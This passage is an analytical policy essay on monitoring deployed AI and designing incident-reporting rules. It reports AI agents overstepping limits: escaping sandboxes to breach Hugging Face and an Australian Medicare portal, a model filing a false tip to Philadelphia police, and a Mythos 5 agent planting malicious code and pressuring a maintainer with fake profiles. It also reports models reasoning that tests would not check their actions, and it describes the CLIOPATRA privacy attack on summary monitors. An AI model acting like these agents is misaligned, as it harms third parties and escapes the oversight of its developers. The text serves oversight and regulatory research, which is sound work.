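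The researchers also used Clio to find errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for groups where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-plays on sensitive themes. Across all groups, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71. But the comparison treats the model's scores as correct, so it cannot reveal a type of harm that both measures miss.

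Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 American elections and when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It expected unforeseen uses in both situations. Tamkin and colleagues say that staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts. Staff do not act automatically on a group of conversations, because its label may not fit every conversation in it.

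Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. This is a serious weakness here, where single events matter most. If Clio keeps only groups of at least 50 conversations, a behaviour must occur at least 50 times in a sample of one million, or once in 20,000 conversations, to appear, even if the grouping is perfect. A coordinated campaign can easily reach that rate, but an agent that breaks into one company will not.

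### Privacy and the loss of rare cases

The minimum group size and the instructions to omit private details are meant to protect users. Tamkin and colleagues describe these measures as layers, none of which is sufficient alone. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the groups that an analyst would see.

An audit of normal traffic does not show what happens when someone tries to defeat the protections. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such attacks in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio. They added artificial medical chats to real conversations from a public dataset, then inserted chats written to make the summaries leak. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. A smaller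 share of chats was vulnerable in larger datasets. The model that audits summaries for private information was unreliable and missed major leaks.

The experiment did not involve Anthropic's live system or any real patient. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, and described mitigations it was exploring. It later commissioned an outside privacy audit, in which the testers could not reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who can both insert conversations and read the published summaries. Such an attacker becomes more plausible as more outsiders see the summaries.

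In spring 2026 Anthropic let three external research institutions run their own studies through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) names them as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. With the same illustrative minimum of 50, a behaviour would have to occur at least once in 5,000 conversations to show up in one of these samples.

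Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee than layers of instructions. Let M be the procedure that produces the summaries, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in only one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee comes from random noise in the procedure, so it does not depend on a model following its instructions.

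Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind at Google, which they describe in *Urania*. It groups conversations with a private clustering algorithm, selects keywords for each group using noisy counts, and bases its summaries on the keywords. In a simple privacy test, it was more robust than a non-private imitation of Clio. Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images with its Nano Banana tool. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that, in the earlier comparison with the Clio imitation, evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries. It also claims that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, but the definition only limits each record's influence and does not reduce it to zero.

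This guarantee also makes rare events harder to find. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and a warning would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the summaries if a particular transcript were absent. Adding the transcript can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, even if the transcript records a disaster. Better software cannot change this, because the definition requires the summaries to hide whether any single record is present. Ten similar transcripts could have a large effect, since the limit on the increase for ten records is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

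When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, keeps the links to individual accounts, and restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff. A regulator who receives only the public version gets summaries with the rare cases removed, which are adequate for following broad trends in use. Someone with authority to read the transcripts has to run any search for one-off failures, whether inside the company or under supervision.

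### From flags to rates

Regulators may also want to know how common a behaviour is. The share of transcripts that a classifier flags is not the answer, because it includes false positives and omits missed cases. If p is the true rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and α its false-positive rate, the flagged share is f = ps + (1 − p)α, which gives

p = (f − α) / (s − α).

This correction works well for common behaviours but can fail completely for rare ones. In the example with 100 true cases, the filter flags 1.000089% of transcripts, and the formula returns the correct number if α is exactly 1%. If the company had instead measured α as 0.99%, the formula would return about 11,300 cases. Few companies could measure an error rate that precisely, so to estimate how often a rare event occurs, a company has to have people read the flagged transcripts and separately test how many cases the search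 misses, for instance by planting some.

Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents reports such rates from reinforcement learning logs. The company searched for milder versions of the reasoning that preceded the incidents, using a classifier to flag episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The share of episodes flagged ranged from 1.7% to 4.1% across five recent models at three stages of training. The largest category of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, at 42.1%, was those in which the model reasoned that the tests would not check for what it was about to do.

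The company also searched for a narrower behaviour, in which a model does something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justifies it on the grounds that the environment is simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In the interactive computer tasks where the behaviour was concentrated, the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. A company could truthfully quote whichever of these figures suited it, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which episodes it covers.

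The reliability of these numbers depends on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 4,000, false positives alone would account for a rate of 0.025%, but they would barely affect a rate of 2.5%. The margins of error around such estimates usually reflect the sample size and not the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic cautions against comparing models directly because the mix of training tasks changed from one to the next. It is also unsure how the mild behaviour relates to the severe kind. The models were right that the training environments were simulated, but they were wrong about this in the incidents.

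### Traffic that no search reaches

Every method so far works only if the search covers the traffic in which the failure occurs. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover a large part of its traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people were producing and rating conversations with Claude on platforms that collect human feedback. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging on those platforms, so nothing they would have flagged went to a reviewer. These people generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

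The raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message a person had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous material. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

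The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the rest. The Risk Report acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the companies that supplied the contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, the unread ones could still include about 35 concerning transcripts, at 95% confidence, even though nothing was found in the 30. One person could have read all 378 in less than two weeks, at ten minutes each.

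Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A fairly simple comparison between the number of requests a company's models answered, taken from billing or computing records, and the number its monitoring system processed might have exposed the gap. A shortfall of 133 million requests would be hard to overlook. The same comparison, applied to lists of evaluation runs, could have revealed the transcripts missing from the July search.

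Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic excludes business customers from its published Clio studies. Its safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not that of certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their data. These customers have good reasons to want such agreements, and some handle the most sensitive work. For their traffic, a regulator has to rely on checks that run while the model is answering, or on the customers' own records.

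Those records may be scattered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists difficulties that practitioners face, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Among them, the parts of an AI system often run on different servers with separate logs, so nobody can easily reconstruct what the whole system did, and employees use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record. Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The report doesn't measure how common these problems are, but the Anthropic cases include examples of several.

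Even a complete log does not establish what a user meant to do. Rao and colleagues list intent among the things usage monitoring captures poorly, and Tamkin and colleagues say the same of Clio. A red-teamer and a terrorist may type the same question. In the contractor review, Anthropic set aside most of the flagged transcripts because of who had sent them. To check whether that was justified, an investigator would need employment records, task assignments and perhaps interviews, none of which are in the log.

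## Writing the rules for incident reports

A company that finds a serious event in its logs may have no legal duty to report it. The duty depends mostly on how lawmakers have defined a reportable event, and the definitions adopted by the end of 2026 fit that year's control incidents poorly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. It breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives the reports, which type of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, who may know the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does after receiving a report. A law also has to set a deadline for reporting and specify what a report must contain.

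### Purpose and recipient

A regulator may want reports to help companies learn from each other's failures, or to hold a company responsible for harm. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because companies that fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information.

American aviation separates the two purposes. Pilots and other staff can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar NASA scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so a neutral recipient is not enough to get companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing than the railways. The developers compete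 hard and guard technical details, and their staff have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes.

Compulsory reports to an enforcement body can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breaches that found requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The threat of exposure may have made companies more careful.

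California's AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), partly separates receiving reports from seeking penalties. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, so developers can't be sure the Attorney General won't see them. Illinois requires developers to report directly to the Attorney General as well as to the state's emergency management agency.

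The rules must also make clear where to send a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of many kinds of accident and forwards each to the right agency. A single contact point like this would be especially useful for incidents involving agents, which can reach a health ministry's systems as easily as a software company's.

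### Who has to report

The American state laws place the duty to report incidents on "frontier developers", which California defines as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A bank or hospital that uses the model has no duty under this law, and neither does a company that only builds a product on it.

California can fine "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section sets no fine for them.

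A regulator that receives reports only from developers will miss information that other people have. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that the American regulator received reports of 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but some came through at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

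Ordinary users seldom contact the government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to application providers, which the state laws do not cover. China has partly addressed this by requiring AI service providers to set up channels for users' reports.

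California accepts confidential reports from anyone through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it skips a public report, it could miss an agent's attack, because the victim sometimes notices the attack first.

### The rules compared

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with Illinois adding mandatory independent audits.

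The EU AI Act requires incident reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and from providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 73). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet Article 55. Those who sign have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

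In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. That same month, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

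| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office | No | Unsettled |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No | Unsettled |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Only certain deception of the developer | Yes |
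| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred; separate rule for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | As in California | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incident | None that binds | The three agencies | Yes | Yes |
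| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Unclear | Apparently yes |

The last entry is an inference. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had acted outside its instructions during testing, so the task force presumably wants to hear about tests as well as products.

### Three definitions of an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in essentially the same words. It is any of the following:

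1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

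A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

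Under this definition, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. California's lawmakers seem to have had a broader definition available, because the same law's chapter on employee protections also counts thefts that lead to property damage or loss.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category extends the reporting duty to cover diffuse harms that the state laws omit. A hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants could count as a serious incident in the EU but not as a critical safety incident in California.

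The American federal agencies define incidents by the agent's behaviour. Their official term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the current administration's name for advanced AI. Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

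"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies treat such actions as a different kind of event, because the agent did what someone told it to. They also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment without hacking anything has caused a control incident.

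They define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that finds an open internet connection in a test that was meant to be sealed, and doesn't use it, would probably qualify. The company would learn that its sandbox has a gap and could close it before a less restrained agent finds it.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

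The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. They used a previously unknown software flaw to escape to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do well on the test. Nobody seems to have told them to break in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

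The first three categories in California's law require harm that did not occur in this case. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, both of which the law lists under catastrophic risk. But nobody was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion.

Only the fourth category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions to complete the test, or they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this one to bring out hacking skill, not deception. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the actual damage fell far short of mass injury. California's officials said that the incident did not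 reach the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result if they had been in force.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators dispute whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, fits the event better, but signing it is voluntary. Article 73 did not apply because its duties concern high-risk systems and had not yet taken effect. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

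By contrast, the breach easily meets the federal agencies' definition of a control incident. OpenAI had permitted the agents to attack practice targets, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. But the agencies published that definition three months after the breach, and following it is voluntary.

Older laws would not have reliably filled the gap. According to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, American public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was privately owned. All 50 states have laws on data breaches, but Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

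GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. This reflects poorly on laws meant to bring such incidents to light.

### Deadlines and what a report contains

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but both periods begin only after the company has noticed something. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the law had required a report, a deadline counted from discovery would have cut at most the last few days from a delay of more than two months, far less than better monitoring would have cut.

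When the reporting period starts also matters. California's begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and New York's when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer could put off that determination while it investigates. This is a realistic concern, because OpenAI said it delayed in the Australian case to finish an internal investigation.

Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents in stages, sending a brief notice soon after discovery and adding details as they learn them. California permits amended reports but does not require them. If a second report were required, a company could meet a short deadline without guessing at causes, and the authority would still get an explanation.

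At present, a report in California or New York needs only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four for New York. The company doesn't have to identify the model, describe its safeguards or supply the transcript. It also doesn't have to state how many runs took place, so the authority can't judge the event relative to how much the model was used.

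Arnold and Llerena say a useful report on the Hugging Face breach would answer questions such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the prompts rewarded, how the models differed from public ones, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, and whether similar events had happened before. A "short and plain statement" could lawfully omit all of this.

Some questions about an incident may be impossible to answer if nobody keeps the records. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. The federal practices call for companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. These requests are sensible, but companies under financial or legal pressure have the most reason to ignore voluntary requests.

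California's office must review each report and, from 2027, publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The law doesn't require the office to investigate the cause or check that the developer has fixed the problem. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and requiring developers to plan repairs and share the lessons.

### Where to set the threshold

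GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena also want a lower threshold, arguing that current laws require companies to know too much before they must report. Often only an investigation can establish whether an event involved deception or shows an increased risk of catastrophe. If companies must report an event only once they know this, the authority may never investigate. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security measures.

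Evidence from other industries suggests that a harm threshold can exclude most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The proportions may be quite different for AI systems, and many near misses share no cause with the disasters that regulators fear. Still, a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would give a regulator almost nothing to learn from before a disaster, and the regulator would hear about the disaster even without a reporting rule.

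The main objection is that if the threshold is too low, regulators could miss the reports that matter among thousands that don't. Anthropic's classifier flagged reckless behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. If companies had to report that kind of behaviour, every million episodes would generate about 250 reports, nearly all describing events in a simulated environment that harmed nobody.

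Some reports would also be trivial. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. The agent carried out an unauthorised transaction outside its task, so the official definition of a control incident, read literally, would cover this case if it did not include the word "significant".

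Companies may disagree about what that word means. The agencies advise them to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale to future work. If a law adopted the definition as it stands, companies might respond as car manufacturers did when the American road safety regulator failed to specify which documents about defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Precise exceptions can also let companies leave incidents unreported. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

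One response is to require reports of only the most serious events. The Bloomberg Government article describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and make reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. This would keep the number of reports down, but reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably be voluntary. The railways' response to their voluntary scheme is a reason not to rely on voluntary reports.

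It would be better to sort incidents by what the agent did and where its actions had effects. The rules could require a company to report promptly whenever an agent, without instruction, entered or altered a system outside the company's control. Such events are fairly easy to recognise, and the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents would have qualified. For attempts that stayed inside a sandbox, the company could send counts every few months, with fuller accounts of the most serious. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic and aggregated reports for similar reasons, and would let regulators adjust the categories as they learn which events matter. The rules would also need an explicit exemption for small purchases like the eggs, which is easier to write than a general definition of significance.

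This rule would still miss serious events inside a developer's own network, such as an agent disabling its monitoring. Those events need their own category, which should omit the state laws' condition that the developer first establish an increased risk of catastrophe.

Another objection is that reports expose secrets. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, and a description of the model could help a competitor. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. These protections seem adequate to keep reports from competitors and journalists, provided the office secures its own computers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that too much confidentiality also has drawbacks. Some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal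 use, even though federal agencies may be better able to judge a threat to national security.

The exemption gives companies less protection from lawsuits. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which is useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which are rules that limit the penalty for companies that report early and candidly.

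Cost is a weak objection while a report consists of four short items. It becomes stronger if lawmakers require reports on more incidents and demand transcripts, causal analysis and repair plans for every one. They can avoid much of the expense by requiring a short notice in most cases and the full evidence only when an authority asks for it. California's law also lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted, so that developers wouldn't have to report the same event twice.

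### Evidence from incident databases

Researchers have tried to measure how well reporting works by studying public databases of AI incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press coverage, for keywords suggesting that companies had done what the EU AI Act and other frameworks require. Of the cases they judged Article 73 to cover, 82.9% contained no evidence that anyone had reported the incident to an authority. Across all 480 cases, 77.1% contained no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires after a high-risk system goes on sale.

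These figures don't show that companies broke the law. The cases date from 2020 to 2026, before the duties for high-risk systems began, and some happened before the Act existed. A report to an authority is also usually confidential, so a news story might not mention it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that public evidence can be missing because the record is incomplete, not because the company failed to act. They had the same difficulty with European data protection law, where 92.2% of 219 relevant cases had too little information to judge.

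Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The researchers found full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of those 24, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected. However, they used the method of detection as one of their indicators of compliance, so much of the difference follows from how they coded the cases. The database also probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone else noticed.

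Anyone designing a report form can learn from what existing records leave out. Wei and Heim say that the public databases often lack the information safety researchers need to learn from an incident, and that industry and government have contributed little to them. They contrast these databases with an American directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. AI companies' own complaint forms don't always include a question about what harm occurred.

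Classification is inconsistent too. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for sorting incidents by cause or harm, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. They also ask when repeated failures count as one incident and when they count as many. In tests in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. This could count as one incident, two or 20, and an authority could not tell which from the four items in a California report. If the form also required the number of affected runs, the number of actions and the model version, the authority could count in whichever way it needed.

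## Collecting evidence from outside the developer

The State Department's website received the 20 visa applications, so the department had its own record of them whether or not Anthropic reported them. An agent that acts on someone else's system usually leaves evidence there. The owner's server logs the visit, staff may complain or post a warning, and files the agent uploads can stay public for months. A regulator can gather this evidence without the developer's cooperation. It can also use government tests and query any model sold to the public.

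One advantage of server logs over transcripts is that the agent doesn't write them. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's monitor did much worse when it could read the agent's claims to be in a simulation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim and relying on the log of the system it entered. But a server log seldom shows why the agent entered the system, so an investigator still needs the transcript.

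### Who noticed first

The table lists the steps from event to publication for eight incidents in 2026. Numbers in brackets are days since the previous step, and a dash marks a step without a firm date.

| Incident | First to notice | Event | Developer aware | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | Found it itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
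| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (29) | 24 September (14) |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | 9 October (2) |
| US visa forms | Apparently Anthropic | May and August | – | – | 9 October |
| Gemini intrusions | – | May | – | – | About September |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Apparently the institute | – | – | – | 4 August |
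| RubyGems attack | RubyGems | 11 May | – | Apparently not before publication | 12 May; OpenAI's role on 11 September |
| German wiki | The wiki's administrator | 24 May to 22 June | About 21 June | Not by 9 September | 4 September |

Victims noticed the high-volume incidents, in which agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and made about 13,000 edits to the wiki in a week. But the people running RubyGems could tell only that someone was attacking it, and they didn't learn whose agents were responsible until four months later.

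Who was first to notice also depends on what counts as noticing. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the outside investigation that revealed the wiki case, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to evaluations and decided the run could continue.

The quieter incidents went unnoticed for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare,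 sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the time between OpenAI's discovery and its email from 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

Accounts differ on when the breach happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, which fits the tabled documents because it was still 18 June in San Francisco at the time. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July and attributes the date to the government. The July date is probably a mistake, since the tabled documents are the better source.

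Philadelphia police had a false tip from an AI model for 81 days without knowing what it was. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached the police department's page on unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, posing as a possible witness. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data but did not mention forms. The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

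Anthropic disclosed the visa forms in the same report. Hoefer says that the State Department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself told the government about them.

The dates are least certain for Google's model Gemini, which hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar says Google took about four months to confirm the breach. Both could be right if Fischer and Presta count from when Google learned of the breach and TechRadar counts from when it happened.

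The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models, so in its case a public authority presumably had the transcripts from the start. A US congressional oversight letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office describes the worst of what the institute made public. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project. Government testing can therefore cause incidents as well as reveal them, and a reporting rule that covers only companies would miss incidents like this one.

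### Evidence that expires

Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. Under that limit, entries from the Medicare breach would have started to disappear on 17 September. Services Australia was still going through its logs on 18 September to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. The companies that Gemini hacked may have had even less to examine if they heard about it only when the public did.

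A regulator that learns of an incident should therefore tell the affected organisations to preserve their logs, without waiting for the report to be confirmed. It should also tell them plainly what happened. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability", and the agency first rated the incident as low in impact. National Herald reports that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing 12 days after the email.

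The companies that host a test or carry its traffic also have records of it. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unexpected outbound traffic from its evaluations before 23 July, and whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question when asked in August. A regulator with the power to demand those logs would not have to rely on voluntary answers.

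### Following the agents' traces

After the Hugging Face breach, researchers with no access to OpenAI's records searched the public internet for other signs of its agents and found many.

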